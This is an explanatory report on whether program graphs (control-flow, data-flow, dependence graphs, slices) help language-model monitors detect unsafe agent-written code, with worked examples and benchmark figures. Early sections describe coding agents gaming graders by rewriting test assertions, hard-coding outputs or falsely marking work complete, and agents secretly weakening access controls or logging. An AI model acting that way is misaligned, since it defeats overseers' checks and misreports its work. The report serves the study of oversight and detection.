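# Do control-flow and data-flow graphs help language-model monitors detect unsafe code?

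## What does a code monitor see, and what are control-flow and data-flow graphs?

A code monitor is a language model that reviews an AI agent's code or actions and scores how suspicious they are. Coding agents write and revise programs faster than people can read them, so the monitor picks out the parts that a person should look at. It usually gets the program as plain text. Compilers and security tools have long used control-flow graphs, which show the orders in which a program's statements can run, and data-flow graphs, which show where each value travels. Giving a monitor those graphs, or a report that a tool derives from them, might help it catch code that looks fine line by line. Few researchers have tried this on agent-written code. Most of the experiments ask models to find security holes in code that people wrote.

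A code monitor may read one file, a diff (the lines that a change adds and removes), or the whole change together with the task description and a log of what the agent did. A diff is short, but it leaves out most of the unchanged code, so a monitor may see a new call to an existing function without seeing what that function does.

The monitor outputs a suspicion score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a person reviews the output. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, used scores from 0 to 1 and a fixed threshold of 0.5. The agents in that study reconciled delivery records through ten tools and wrote no code, but the monitor faced the usual trade-off between missed attempts and false alarms. With one prompt, a small monitor built on Llama 3.1 8B caught 13 of 14 attempts to game the score but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another prompt, it flagged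 none of the honest failures but caught only 4 of the 14 attempts. The samples are small, but a reviewer who gets more false alarms than real ones will probably stop reading them. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, recommends that anyone testing a new model on a coding benchmark run some or all of the outputs through a model judge and examine the ones it flags.

### Three things to look for

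An accidental vulnerability is a security flaw that nobody intended, such as a forgotten bounds check. Reward hacking means passing the tests or the grader without doing the task they were meant to check. *hacktrace* (2026) describes the common forms in coding, in which agents rewrite test assertions, hard-code expected outputs or write special cases for the inputs they can see. Sabotage is harm that an agent deliberately adds to code while completing its assigned task. In *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage When Coding Agents Are Insider Threats*, the agent secretly weakens access controls, logging or network boundaries while completing an engineering job.

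A missing bounds check looks the same whether an agent left it out by mistake or removed it on purpose, so a monitor that reads only the code can find the flaw but cannot determine the intent. A reward hack may contain no security flaw, and to recognise one, the monitor needs the task description and often the tests.

A code monitor also has to tell a hack from an honest failure, which is hard. Kezendirane scripted three episodes with the same visible score (1.0) and the same true progress (half the orders correctly done). In the first, the agent made ordinary mistakes. In the second, it marked orders complete without reconciling them, and in the third, it removed the unfinished orders from the list used to compute the score. Because the numbers are identical, the episodes can only be told apart by what the agent did.

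### One function, four graphs

The harmless C function below returns the element at position `i` of a buffer, or -1 if `i` is past the end. The numbers are unsigned, meaning they cannot be negative, so one comparison is enough.

```c
1  int read_at(const int *buf, unsigned len, unsigned i)
2  {
3      int value = -1;
4      if (i < len) {
5          value = buf[i];
6      }
7      return value;
8  }
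```

The abstract syntax tree (AST) shows how expressions and statements nest. Each indented item below has one edge to the item it sits under, so the tree has nineteen edges.

```
function read_at
  parameter buf
  parameter len
  parameter i
  body
    declaration (line 3)
      value
      -1
    if (line 4)
      <
        i
        len
      block
        assignment (line 5)
          value
          index
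            buf
            i
    return (line 7)
      value
```

A reader can see the guard here because the assignment sits inside the `if`, but that depends partly on how the programmer wrote the check. The programmer could instead write `if (i >= len) return -1;` and put `return buf[i];` on the next line, which would make the read a sibling of the `if` rather than its descendant. Stoltman, Tang and Cai (2026) point out in *Representation Matters* that an AST encodes neither execution order nor the movement of values, so an AST alone cannot show whether a check guards a dangerous operation.

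The other three graphs need only the lines that do something, so line numbers can be their nodes. Line 1 stands for the function's entry, where the parameters get their values.

| Graph | Edges |
|---|---|
| Control-flow graph | 1→3, 3→4, 4→5 (true), 4→7 (false), 5→7, 7→exit |
| Data-flow graph | 1→4 (`i`), 1→4 (`len`), 1→5 (`buf`), 1→5 (`i`), 3→7 (`value`), 5→7 (`value`) |
| Program dependence graph | the six data-flow edges, plus the control dependences 1→3, 1→4, 1→7 and 4→5 (true) |

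The control-flow graph (CFG) shows the orders in which the statements can execute. Only line 4 branches, to line 5 if the comparison is true and to line 7 if it is false.

The data-flow graph (DFG) links each place where a value is set, called a definition, to the places where that value is used. *Sliced Slices* (2014) gives the usual rule that a definition of a variable reaches a later point if some control-flow path leads there without passing another definition of the same variable. Line 3 sets `value`, and that definition reaches line 7 along the false branch. On the true branch, line 5 overwrites `value` first, so line 7 has two incoming edges for `value`, one from line 3 and one from line 5.

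There is no data-flow edge from line 4 to line 5 because the comparison doesn't set any variable. The comparison and the read both use `i`, but a DFG alone doesn't show that the comparison protects the read.

The program dependence graph (PDG) adds that. In 1987 Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, defined it for optimising compilers, with no thought of security review. Their definition rests on post-dominance: a node W post-dominates a node V if every path from V to the exit passes through W. A node Y is then control dependent on a node X if two conditions hold:

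1. some path leads from X to Y on which Y post-dominates every node in between;
2. Y does not post-dominate X.

Roughly, one way out of X guarantees that Y runs and the other does not.

Line 5 is control dependent on line 4, with the label "true", because it meets both conditions. The path 4→5 has no nodes in between, so the first condition holds. The path 4→7→exit avoids line 5, so line 5 does not post-dominate line 4 and the second condition holds too. Line 7, the return, does not depend on the comparison in line 4. Every path from line 4 to the exit goes through line 7, so the second condition fails. Lines 3, 4 and 7 run whenever the function runs. Ferrante and colleagues attach such statements to an artificial entry node, and line 1 serves as that node in the table.

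The control dependence 4→5 (true) is the edge that shows the check guarding the read. The early-return version of the function has a quite different AST, but the same edge runs from the comparison to the read, with the label "false".

But the guard protects the read only if the program checks and uses the same value of `i`. The data edges show that it does, because both uses of `i` get their value from line 1. If someone inserted `i = i + 4;` between the check and the read, the control dependence would remain, but the data edge into the read would start at the new line. Some mistakes change no edges. For example, if `i < len` becomes `i <= len`, the function can read one element past the end of the buffer, but the dependence graph keeps the same ten edges and only the text of a node changes. The graph also doesn't establish that `len` is the true length of `buf`, which is up to the caller.

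### The code property graph and the slice

A code property graph (CPG) merges the AST, the CFG and the PDG into one graph that a program can query. *Modeling and Discovering Vulnerabilities with Code Property Graphs* (Yamaguchi, Golde and colleagues, 2014) introduced it to mine large amounts of source code for vulnerabilities. Many later experiments use Joern, an open-source analysis tool. Its documentation page *Code Property Graph* describes a CPG as typed nodes, labeled directed edges, and key-value pairs on the nodes, such as a method's name. Several edges can connect the same two nodes. In `read_at`, a CFG edge connects the comparison to the assignment because the read can come next, and a PDG edge connects them because the read depends on the comparison's outcome.

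Merging is useful for queries that combine the views. For example, a query could find every array read that has no incoming control dependence from a comparison mentioning its index. The array reads and comparisons come from the syntax, and the control dependence comes from the PDG. On `read_at`, this query returns nothing, but it would return line 5 if the check were deleted.

Program slicing goes from the graph back to source code. Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, in *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, credit the idea to Mark Weiser and define a slice, for a given variable and point in the program, as all statements that might affect the variable's value at that point. With a PDG, these statements can be found by following edges backwards. *HoRStify* (2023), an analyser for smart contracts, defines the backward slice of a node as every node with a path to it in the PDG. For line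 5 of `read_at`, the backward slice contains lines 1, 4 and 5, which are the parameters, the check and the read. Line 3 is excluded because its only outgoing edge leads to the return. A forward slice follows edges forwards to find what a statement can affect, so the forward slice of line 4 contains lines 5 and 7.

A slice removes almost nothing from eight lines of code, but in a function of several hundred lines it could put a check and a read that are pages apart on one screen. The starting point also matters a good deal. A backward slice of `read_at` from its return statement includes every line that does anything.

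### How structure reaches a language model

A model that reads text cannot take in a graph as it stands. The experiments use four forms.

The plainest is the graph written out as text. Joern exports graphs in a markup-heavy format meant for drawing software, which Stoltman and colleagues convert into one row per node with the line number, node type and code. The check in `read_at` would appear roughly as `4 | comparison | i < len`. A list of at most 15 dependencies follows the rows. The list doesn't give each dependency's category, so the model has to infer whether it means "feeds a value into" or "decides whether this runs". One of their real cases is structured much like `read_at`. A function in FreeRDP, a remote-desktop program, compares a requested number of items with the remaining data before it allocates memory for them. The PDG shows that the number flows into both the comparison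 and the allocation, and that the comparison controls the allocation.

A slice is already source code, so it needs no such conversion. The model gets lines 1, 4 and 5 and reads them like any other program.

A static analyser, a tool that derives facts about a program without running it, can also read the graphs itself and report its findings in words. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, built one for C and C++ that writes up to twelve notes per function, each about one sensitive operation. Under "holds here" a note lists the conditions that are true on every path to the operation, and under "concern" it lists what the function fails to guarantee. For line 5, "holds here" would include `i < len`. Deleting the check would replace that condition with a concern about a missing upper bound. A claim can be wrong whether it is an assurance (that something is safe or a check is present) or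 an alarm (that something is unsafe or a check is missing).

The fourth form compares the graphs from before and after a change. *Catching Infrastructure Sabotage* works on configuration code, the files that set up servers, networks and permissions. Its monitor first uses fixed rules to compute how the security-relevant structure differs between the existing and the changed configuration. A trusted model then scores the change using both that difference and the raw diff. The companion abstract, *Democratizing Agent Deployment Safety*, calls the extra input control-flow and data-flow graph diffs. Applied to `read_at`, this kind of comparison would show that the edge 4→5 is gone and that the read now depends only on the function being called. This form suits agents well because they mostly change existing code, but it needs a version from before the change, which a newly written program lacks.

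### Measuring whether a monitor works

Suppose that an agent submits 1,000 changes and 10 of them are harmful.

| Monitor | Harmful changes caught | Harmless changes flagged | Accuracy | False-negative rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Real monitor, low threshold | 8 of 10 | 50 of 990 | 94.8% | 20% | 5.1% |
| Same monitor, high threshold | 5 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 98.5% | 50% | 1.0% |

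Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, and the monitor that flags nothing has the highest accuracy here. Recall is the share of harmful code that a monitor catches, and the false-negative rate is the share it misses, so the two add up to 100%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless code that it flags. The last two rows describe one monitor at two thresholds. Because the threshold affects both recall and FPR, a recall figure means little without the FPR at the same threshold.

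Testers usually solve this by choosing the FPR first. They set the threshold so that, say, 1% of the harmless samples score above it, then count how many of the harmful ones do. Both abstracts on infrastructure sabotage report their misses at 1% FPR. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024), which introduced the PrimeVul dataset of human-written C and C++ functions, uses a stricter limit of 0.5%.

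PrimeVul also shows how accuracy can mislead on a large test set. The set holds 695 vulnerable functions and 25,216 benign ones, so a program that always answers "safe" scores 97.3%. The paper tested five fine-tuned models of up to 7 billion parameters, and their accuracy ranged from about 96.7% to 97.3%, always slightly below that program's score. At a 0.5% false-positive rate, they missed between 89% and 97% of the vulnerable functions. StarCoder2, after training on PrimeVul itself, caught about 72 of the 695, with up to 126 false alarms. These models are old and small, so the results are better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about what current models can detect.

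The other common test pairs a vulnerable function with its fixed version, which often differs by only a line or two. Half the samples are vulnerable, so always answering "safe" earns 50% and accuracy is less misleading. But accuracy still doesn't show whether a model tends to answer "safe" or "vulnerable", so Liu and Gao report results for the vulnerable and patched versions separately. Without any notes, one DeepSeek model found 45% of the vulnerable versions. Another, with reasoning switched on, found 78% but correctly labeled only 36% of the patched versions safe. It was more likely to call code vulnerable, but not much better at telling the two versions apart.

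PrimeVul's paired score is stricter, since it counts a pair as correct only when the model labels both versions correctly. The other possible outcomes are calling both vulnerable, calling both benign, and reversing the two labels. Random guessing gets 25% of pairs right. StarCoder2 got 2.3%, because it called both versions benign in 88% of pairs. A good paired score would show that a model can tell a missing check from a present one, but not how many false alarms it raises on a thousand ordinary changes, nearly all of them harmless.

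## Can a graph tell a model anything that the source code does not?

A reader can redraw all four graphs of `read_at` by hand from its eight lines of code. This suggests a simple argument against giving graphs to a monitor. A tool computes the graph from source code the monitor already has, so the graph adds nothing about whether the code is harmful.

Information theory makes this exact. Let S be the source code that the monitor reads, G the graph, and Y the answer to "is this code harmful?". The mutual information I(Y; S) measures how much S reduces the uncertainty about Y. If a fixed procedure g produces the graph, so that G = g(S), then

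I(Y; S, G) = I(Y; S) + I(Y; G | S) = I(Y; S)

The term I(Y; G | S) is the information G adds about Y once S is known. It is zero because S determines G.

Replacing the source with the graph cannot add information either, and may lose some. By the data processing inequality, I(Y; G) ≤ I(Y; S). For example, a monitor that received only the edges of the dependence graph could not tell `i < len` from the faulty `i <= len`.

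### The argument assumes a perfect reader

The equation is correct, but it describes a reader with unlimited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the problem with encrypted messages. In Shannon's theory, an intercepted message holds as much information about the enemy's plans before decryption as after it, because unlimited computation could break the code. But the decrypted version is more useful to anyone who has to act on the message.

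Their alternative measure limits the reader to a set V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability to each possible answer y. The remaining uncertainty is the expected surprise of the best predictor in the set, and the usable information is how far the input lowers it:

H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log f[x](y)]

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here ∅ stands for no input. If V contains every possible predictor, the measure reduces to Shannon's. With a smaller V, processing the input can increase the usable information. For a code monitor, V would be whatever a particular model can work out from its prompt before answering. A dependence graph that adds zero bits in Shannon's sense could still help that model.

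In related work on choosing training data, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that how much structure an object contains depends on the observer's computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength from only the rules and a learning algorithm, although classical theory seems to imply that it learned almost nothing. If this idea carries over to prompts, a graph might help a weak monitor but not a strong one that can work out the same edges from the code. The graph might instead help only the strong monitor if the weak one can't interpret it.

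The 2020 theory defines usable information so that it can never be negative, by assuming that the reader can ignore extra input. This assumption fits language models badly, because nothing guarantees that they can. In a pilot with 30 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, Liu and Gao found that one model judged 10 pairs correctly without their analyser's facts and 11 with them, but only 5 or 6 when the same facts were presented as a checklist.

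### What a graph could add in practice

The most obvious benefit is that the tool does some of the reasoning in advance. A model can easily confirm that the check in `read_at` protects the read in eight lines of code, but doing the same in a function with forty branches takes many steps, and the model can make a mistake at any of them.

A graph can also bring distant statements together, as a slice does. For example, an edge list puts a check on the same row as the operation it protects.

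A slice also removes information by dropping irrelevant code. An ideal reader would gain nothing from this, but a language model might if the extra code distracts it.

The equation stops applying when the tool reads files that the monitor doesn't. Suppose the monitor sees a diff D and the tool analyses the whole repository R. Then G = g(R), D no longer determines G, and I(Y; D, G) can exceed I(Y; D) even for a perfect reader. For example, `read_at` is safe only if its callers pass the true length of the buffer, and the monitor can't tell whether they do from those eight lines. A graph that covers the callers might show this. The operator could instead show the monitor the callers' source, and then the graph would again be only a convenience. But a large repository may not fit in the prompt, and reading all of it for every change would be expensive.

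Apart from unseen files, all of these benefits depend on models having trouble with program structure in the first place.

### Do models misread program structure?

On short programs, a graph would tell at least one model little that it can't already work out from the source code. Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to reason step by step and predict the output of 135 Python samples. They extracted the factual claims from its reasoning, such as "this branch is taken" or "this variable holds 3", and translated them into a small formal language. They then checked claims about static structure against the program's control and data flow, and claims about a particular run against a recorded execution.

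The model made 1,257 claims. None of the 337 about static structure was wrong, so a checker with the program's graphs would have had nothing to correct. The other 920 contained about ten errors, all in values specific to the run, such as a miscounted length or number of loop iterations. The model's final answers were right 98% of the time on one set of samples and 100% on the other.

Zero errors in 337 claims is good evidence of accuracy on programs like these. If the claims were independent, it would put the true error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, but claims about the same program aren't independent. A bigger limitation is that the check covers only what the model mentioned, so it can't detect a dependence the model overlooked. The task also fixes the input, so the model follows one execution, whereas a security reviewer has to consider every input an attacker might send. In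 the pilot on vulnerable functions, Liu and Gao noticed that the model's local claims were almost always correct and that its errors were ones of omission and judgement.

*CoRe* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested for omissions directly. It used 180 functions of 21 to 100 lines from programming-competition code in C/C++, Java and Python. A tool proposed the dependences in each function, and two of the researchers checked them by hand. Ten models then answered three kinds of question: whether one program element depends on another, what chain of steps connects them, and which elements affect a given one. *CoRe* scores the yes/no answers by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right. A chain or a list of elements counts only if it is entirely correct.

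| Model | Yes/no dependence (F1, %) | Correct chain (%) | Complete list of sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 82.1 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 75.8 | 41.1 | 13.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5 | 3.3 |

The scores in the last column are very low partly because a model gets credit only for a complete list of sources. For information flow, which combines data and control dependences, a target has 17 sources on average. A model that got each one right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a complete list only about 42% of the time. For control dependences, which have about four sources per target, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of these models, gave the complete list in 75.7% of cases, compared with 49.4% for data dependences. It was therefore fairly good at finding the conditions that decide whether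 a line runs, but worse at finding where the line's values come from.

The models make more errors where a graph ought to be most useful. The rate of correct chains fell by 8.9% to 15.8% from the shortest functions to the longest, and by 24.4% to 44.6% from functions with few conditions to those with many. Loops also caused errors, because a later line can affect an earlier one. Claude 3.7's F1 score dropped by 49.5% on these backward dependences. When the prompt contained only the target function instead of the whole file, performance rose by up to 5.7%, which supports removing irrelevant text.

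These results are compatible with Liu and Gao's, because a model can be right about every dependence it mentions and still omit others. But the ten models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and newer ones have probably improved.

In *Do Code LLMs Do Static Analysis?*, Su and McMillan (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini and two smaller models write out whole syntax trees, data-flow graphs and call graphs, which show which functions call which. The models did this poorly, although they were good at summarising, translating and generating code. Part of the problem may be the format, since the reference syntax trees were long XML documents. Training the smaller models on static analysis made them better at the simple analysis tasks but not at the coding tasks. Evidently a model can do useful work on code without being able to write out its graph, so failing to do so is weak evidence that the model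 needs to be given one.

Tests stricter than output prediction can expose models' weaknesses even on short programs. *CoRE* (2026), a separate benchmark despite the name, checks whether models can handle different implementations of the same task and asks them about intermediate steps. The eight models tested were much less consistent across implementations than a single score would suggest. They also showed what the paper calls "superficial execution", relying on shortcuts instead of following the code.

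### From one function to a repository

Xie and colleagues excluded functions that call other functions in the program, because a dependence chain could then run through more code than would fit in one prompt. Real software consists largely of such calls. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) asks models how whole repositories behave when their tests run. For the median question, the run makes 603 calls to 28 different functions across 7 files, with calls nested eight deep. It executes nearly 4,000 lines, counting repeats but excluding third-party libraries. A model that never misreads a 20-line program may well lose track of a value in a run of that size.

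Some calls don't name their target. In an indirect call, the program stores a function's address in a variable, called a function pointer, and calls whatever function is at that address. A reader has to trace the variable to find out which code runs. *ICALL-BENCH* (2026) tests whether models can identify these targets in 50 real C and C++ programs, which contain between 21 and 7,473 indirect calls each. The largest program has over a million lines. The models work from compiled code, which is harder to read than source, so their scores would understate what a source-code monitor can do. But a source-code monitor still has to identify the target whenever the agent's change involves a call through a function pointer.

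Other tests come closer to ordinary source code. *An Execution-Verified Multi-Language Benchmark for Code Semantic Reasoning* (2026) ran 10,583 programs in Python, JavaScript and Java and recorded which functions called which. It then tested ten models on a held-out subset and reports reasoning failures that a test-pass rate would not reveal. The programs come from real repositories, but each is a single file with stand-ins for its dependencies, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can follow calls through a whole project. *CodeGlance* compared seven models and found that they performed substantially worse when the code relied on functions unfamiliar to them. Longer executions and more complex control flow also affected how hard the questions were.

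Models therefore probably need more help with a repository than with a short function. It is less certain that a graph provides that help, because static tools have trouble with some of the same code, and a graph may be least reliable where the model needs it most. Xie and colleagues name pointers and indirect memory access as a challenge for both traditional analysers and language models. They also labeled their functions partly by hand because no existing tool was accurate enough across all the languages.

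### Can models use structure when they get it?

Even a correct graph is useless if the model can't read it. Stoltman and colleagues compared source code with graphs for finding vulnerabilities, while other experiments have tested more generally how well models read structure.

Xu, You and Ma (2025), in *When Structure Doesn't Help*, used graphs whose nodes carry text, such as papers linked by citations or web pages linked to each other. The main model was Vicuna-7B, and one of its tasks was to assign each node to a category. It received one of three inputs:

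- the node and its neighbours in a fixed tree order, with numerical codes for their positions in the graph;
- the node and a random sample of its neighbours, without the codes;
- the node alone.

Average accuracy over six datasets was 69.5% with the full structure, 74.5% with the random neighbours and 75.3% with the node alone. Nearly all of that difference comes from two datasets in which linked nodes tend to belong to different categories, so the neighbours can mislead the model. Over the other four, the averages were nearly equal, at 75.5%, 76.3% and 74.6% respectively. The structure was no more useful to a 13-billion-parameter model or a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

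This result is a reason not to assume that models make good use of graphs, but it transfers poorly to code review. A paper's abstract usually shows its subject, so the links add little. In code, the line `value = buf[i];` is the same with or without a check in front of it, and only its relation to other lines shows whether it is safe. The experiment also supplied structure as numerical codes, whereas a code monitor would typically get a written list of edges.

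Dong, Zhao and Harvey (2026), in *Code vs Serialized AST Inputs for LLM-Based Code Summarization*, trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to write one-sentence summaries of real Python functions. They used about 30,000 examples and repeated the training with four kinds of input. Three were syntax trees, written out as text, that replaced the source code. BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences a summary shares with a human-written one.

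| Input | BLEU-4 | Average input length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | 23.48 | 118 |
| Tree with names, in brackets | 23.22 | 659 |
| Tree with names, as numbered nodes | 23.07 | 471 |
| Tree with node types only | 11.75 | 134 |

The trees with names did about as well as the code but took four to six times as many tokens. Removing the names and values halved the score. For a function that deletes a file, the model trained only on node types wrote "Removes the directory." Much of the meaning is evidently in the names, so a graph without its text is a poor substitute for source code.

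Unsurprisingly, the full trees brought no improvement. A syntax tree mostly restates nesting, which Python already shows through indentation, so the parser saves the model very little work. Data-flow edges take more effort to derive, and this experiment didn't test them.

The clearest gain came from changing how a model represents code during training. In *Grammar-Based Code Representation*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the rules of Python's grammar to the vocabulary of two small models, so that each program became a sequence of rules and ordinary tokens encoding its syntax tree. They trained these models further on about 10 billion tokens of Python, and trained ordinary versions on the same data as plain text. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the 1.3-billion-parameter model solved 63.4% with grammar rules and 43.9% without. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved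 63.4% with them and 50.6% without. The gains were smaller on MBPP, another set of programming problems: 6.9 and 4.5 percentage points, respectively.

The plain-text models made almost no syntax errors, so a reduction in those errors can't explain this result. Liang and colleagues think that the grammar makes small but important differences easier to notice, because two programs that differ by one or two tokens can have quite different sequences of grammar rules. A monitor's task is similar to telling a correct program from a nearly identical wrong one.

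But the models were tested mainly on writing code, and they were tiny by current standards. More training data also partly compensated for the missing grammar. OpenCoder-1.5B, an ordinary model trained on over 900 billion tokens, scored 70.6% on MBPP, ahead of both grammar-based models before instruction tuning. And the method requires retraining, so someone who runs a monitor on a commercial model and can change only the prompt can't use it.

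## Do graphs beat source code when models look for vulnerabilities?

The most direct comparison comes from RepBench, the benchmark Stoltman and colleagues built for *Representation Matters*. Its best graph prompts scored almost 30 percentage points higher than its source-code prompts, without any retraining. But the source prompts included other code from the same file, while the graph prompts covered only the function being checked, so much of the gain may come from showing the model less text. Two other experiments also limited the source to one function. Graphs helped by about 7 points in one, while the source alone beat every graph in the other.

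### How RepBench works

RepBench contains 107 human-written C and C++ functions from 30 projects, all taken from PrimeVul. Of these, 55 are vulnerable and 52 are repaired versions. Fifty-six of the functions involve integer overflows, in which a calculation produces a number too large for its variable and the number wraps round to a small one. Another 23 involve double frees, in which a program releases the same memory twice, and 22 involve the use of memory after its release. The other six involve heap overflows and integer underflows.

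Each prompt gives the type of flaw, the operations where it usually occurs, and a checklist: find the dangerous operation, trace where its data comes from, look for a check, decide whether the check protects the operation, and answer "vulnerable" or "safe". If there is room, the prompt also includes solved examples in ordinary source code, even when the function to be judged appears only as a graph. One model, qwen3.6-plus, answered each prompt once.

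Joern reads the complete file to get the declarations and macros the target function relies on, then exports graphs for only that function. The converter writes out the rows of code and the list of dependencies. The list refers to nodes by Joern's internal numbers, which mean nothing to the model by themselves.

Stoltman and colleagues call these prompts "graph-only", which is a bit misleading because the node rows repeat most of the function's code, line by line. The converter also lists at most 15 dependencies, so most of the graph may be missing. All ten edges of `read_at`'s dependence graph would fit, but a function of several hundred lines has many more.

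The benchmark also leaves out functions for which Joern produced an empty or broken graph. A monitor can't skip such code, so graphs would probably do somewhat worse in practice.

### The results

| Input | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 54 of 101 | 53.5% |
| CFG | 70 of 103 | 68.0% |
| PDG | 69 of 100 | 69.0% |
| AST | 75 of 104 | 72.1% |
| CFG + PDG | 76 of 103 | 73.8% |
| AST + CFG | 82 of 102 | 80.4% |
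| AST + PDG | 84 of 101 | 83.2% |
| Source + PDG | 67 of 102 | 65.7% |
| Source + AST | 70 of 101 | 69.3% |
| Source + AST + CFG + PDG | 72 of 98 | 73.5% |

The totals differ because the table omits replies without a usable verdict. Counting those as errors gives 78.5% for AST + PDG and 50.5% for source, so the gap barely changes.

Given source code, the model did little or no better than a program that always answers "vulnerable", which would score 51.4% on these functions. Source code could be a poor input, or something could have been wrong with these prompts.

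The graph prompts were also much shorter:

| Input | Average length (tokens) | Prompts over the size limit |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 10,767 | 43.9% |
| Graphs only | 5,973 | 10.7% |
| Source and graphs | 12,938 | 59.9% |

Prompts could have at most 50,000 characters. If a prompt was longer, the program first removed the solved examples and then, if necessary, cut the code or graph text. AST + PDG prompts averaged 7,980 tokens, about a quarter fewer than source-code prompts.

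Stoltman and colleagues report separate accuracy for vulnerable and repaired functions only for all ten inputs combined, so their figures don't show whether AST + PDG gained its accuracy by catching more flaws or by raising fewer false alarms. Across the ten inputs, the model correctly labeled 66.0% of the vulnerable functions and 76.1% of the repaired ones, so it flagged about 24% of the repaired functions. At that rate, 990 harmless changes would produce nearly 240 false alarms. Ordinary harmless code would probably produce fewer, because repaired functions look very much like vulnerable ones.

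Stoltman and colleagues also tried a more detailed dependence graph that labelled operations that might cause or reveal a flaw. With this graph, the model judged 11 of 19 functions correctly. Eight of the 19 were not in the main set, so the score isn't directly comparable with the others. The graph came from the compiler's internal version of the program, where names and types are harder to recognise. This may be why the extra detail didn't help more.

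### How certain is the 30-point gain?

The gap between AST + PDG and source is 29.7 points. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of answers, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = √(0.832 × 0.168/101 + 0.535 × 0.465/101) ≈ 0.062

An approximate 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from about 18 to 42 points, so chance alone is a poor explanation for the whole gap.

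This calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent, but both inputs cover the same functions. A paired analysis would suit the data better and might give a narrower interval, but it requires the result for each function. On the other hand, the functions aren't fully independent, since many come from the same project and some may be two versions of the same function. AST + PDG is also the best of nine alternatives to source, so its score is probably partly due to luck.

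The ranking among the graphs is much less certain. AST + PDG beat AST + CFG by 2.8 points, which amounts to two more correct answers. Stoltman and colleagues advise caution about differences of one to three points because each prompt got only one reply.

None of this addresses whether the graphs caused the gain. A biased comparison can have a narrow interval too.

### An overflow in FreeRDP

One of the functions shows both why graphs might help and why the comparison is hard to trust. It is the FreeRDP function that checks how much data is left in a message before allocating memory for a list of items. Its name is `msusb_mspipes_read`, and each item takes up twelve bytes of the message. These are the vulnerable check and its repair:

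```c
/* vulnerable */
if (Stream_GetRemainingCapacity(s) < 12 * NumberOfPipes)
    return NULL;

/* repaired */
if (Stream_GetRemainingCapacity(s) / 12 < NumberOfPipes)
    return NULL;
```

According to the bug report hosted by FreeRDP, `NumberOfPipes` is an unsigned 32-bit number taken from the message, so an attacker can choose it. If it is 357,913,942, multiplying it by 12 gives 4,294,967,304, which is 8 more than 2³². A 32-bit variable can't hold the product, so it wraps round to 8. Any message with at least eight bytes left then passes the check, and the program reads far past the end of the data. Red Hat notes that the victim would first have to connect to a malicious server with USB sharing switched on. The fix replaces the multiplication with a division, which can't overflow here.

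RepBench's case study uses the repaired function, so the right answer is "safe". Given only the source code, the model answered "vulnerable". It focused on the division and did not recognise the line as a check. Given AST + PDG, it answered "safe" and correctly explained that the check limits `NumberOfPipes` before the allocation. Stoltman and colleagues credit the graph with making the link between the check and the allocation explicit.

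But the model judged this function correctly with all six graph-only prompts, including the one with only the AST and the one with only the CFG, neither of which contains a dependence edge. So it evidently didn't need to be shown that the number flows into both the check and the allocation. The six prompts were alike in showing only the target function.

The model gave the wrong answer on all three prompts that combined source and graphs, although the longest was only 26,008 characters, well under the limit. It blamed a different function in the file, which calculates a buffer size as `16 + NumberOfPipes * 20`.

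The model's suspicion had some basis, since that sum is exactly 2³² and wraps to 0 if `NumberOfPipes` is 214,748,364. Whether an attacker could get such a number into the function depends on code elsewhere. The original bug report also lists a closely related function, `msusb_msconfig_read`, whose check computes `6 + NumInterfaces * 2` and can overflow in the same way. A model that finds a real flaw elsewhere in a file would still lose the point, because RepBench only scores the target function. The source template, as printed, asks the model to review "the following C/C++ code" without naming a function. The graph template doesn't name one either, but it doesn't need to.

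The case also can't show that the graph detects the bug. The vulnerable version has the same dependences as the repaired one and differs only in the text of one node, as when `i < len` became `i <= len` in `read_at`. A model that labels code safe whenever it contains a check would label the repaired version correctly and miss the vulnerable one.

### The missing control

RepBench never shows the model the target function's source by itself. This is the control that would separate the effect of the graph from the effect of dropping the rest of the file. If F is the accuracy it would produce, the gain splits into two parts:

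29.7 = (F − 53.5) + (83.2 − F)

The first bracket is the gain from showing the model only one function, and the second is the gain from the graphs. The graphs would account for the entire improvement if F were 53.5% and none of it if F were 83.2%.

The AST prompt, which contains the function's code in rows plus its nesting, is the closest to this control and scored 72.1%. If the function's plain source did equally well, nearly 19 of the 30 points would come from dropping the rest of the file and about 11 from adding the PDG. The same interval calculation gives a range of about zero to 22 points for the PDG's contribution.

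F could also be much lower than that. In Liu and Gao's test on paired PrimeVul functions, the DeepSeek model with reasoning on averaged 57% over the vulnerable and patched versions when given only the function's source. If qwen3.6-plus did no better, most of RepBench's gain would come from the graphs. The two tests aren't closely comparable, though, because RepBench's prompts tell the model which flaw to look for and often include examples.

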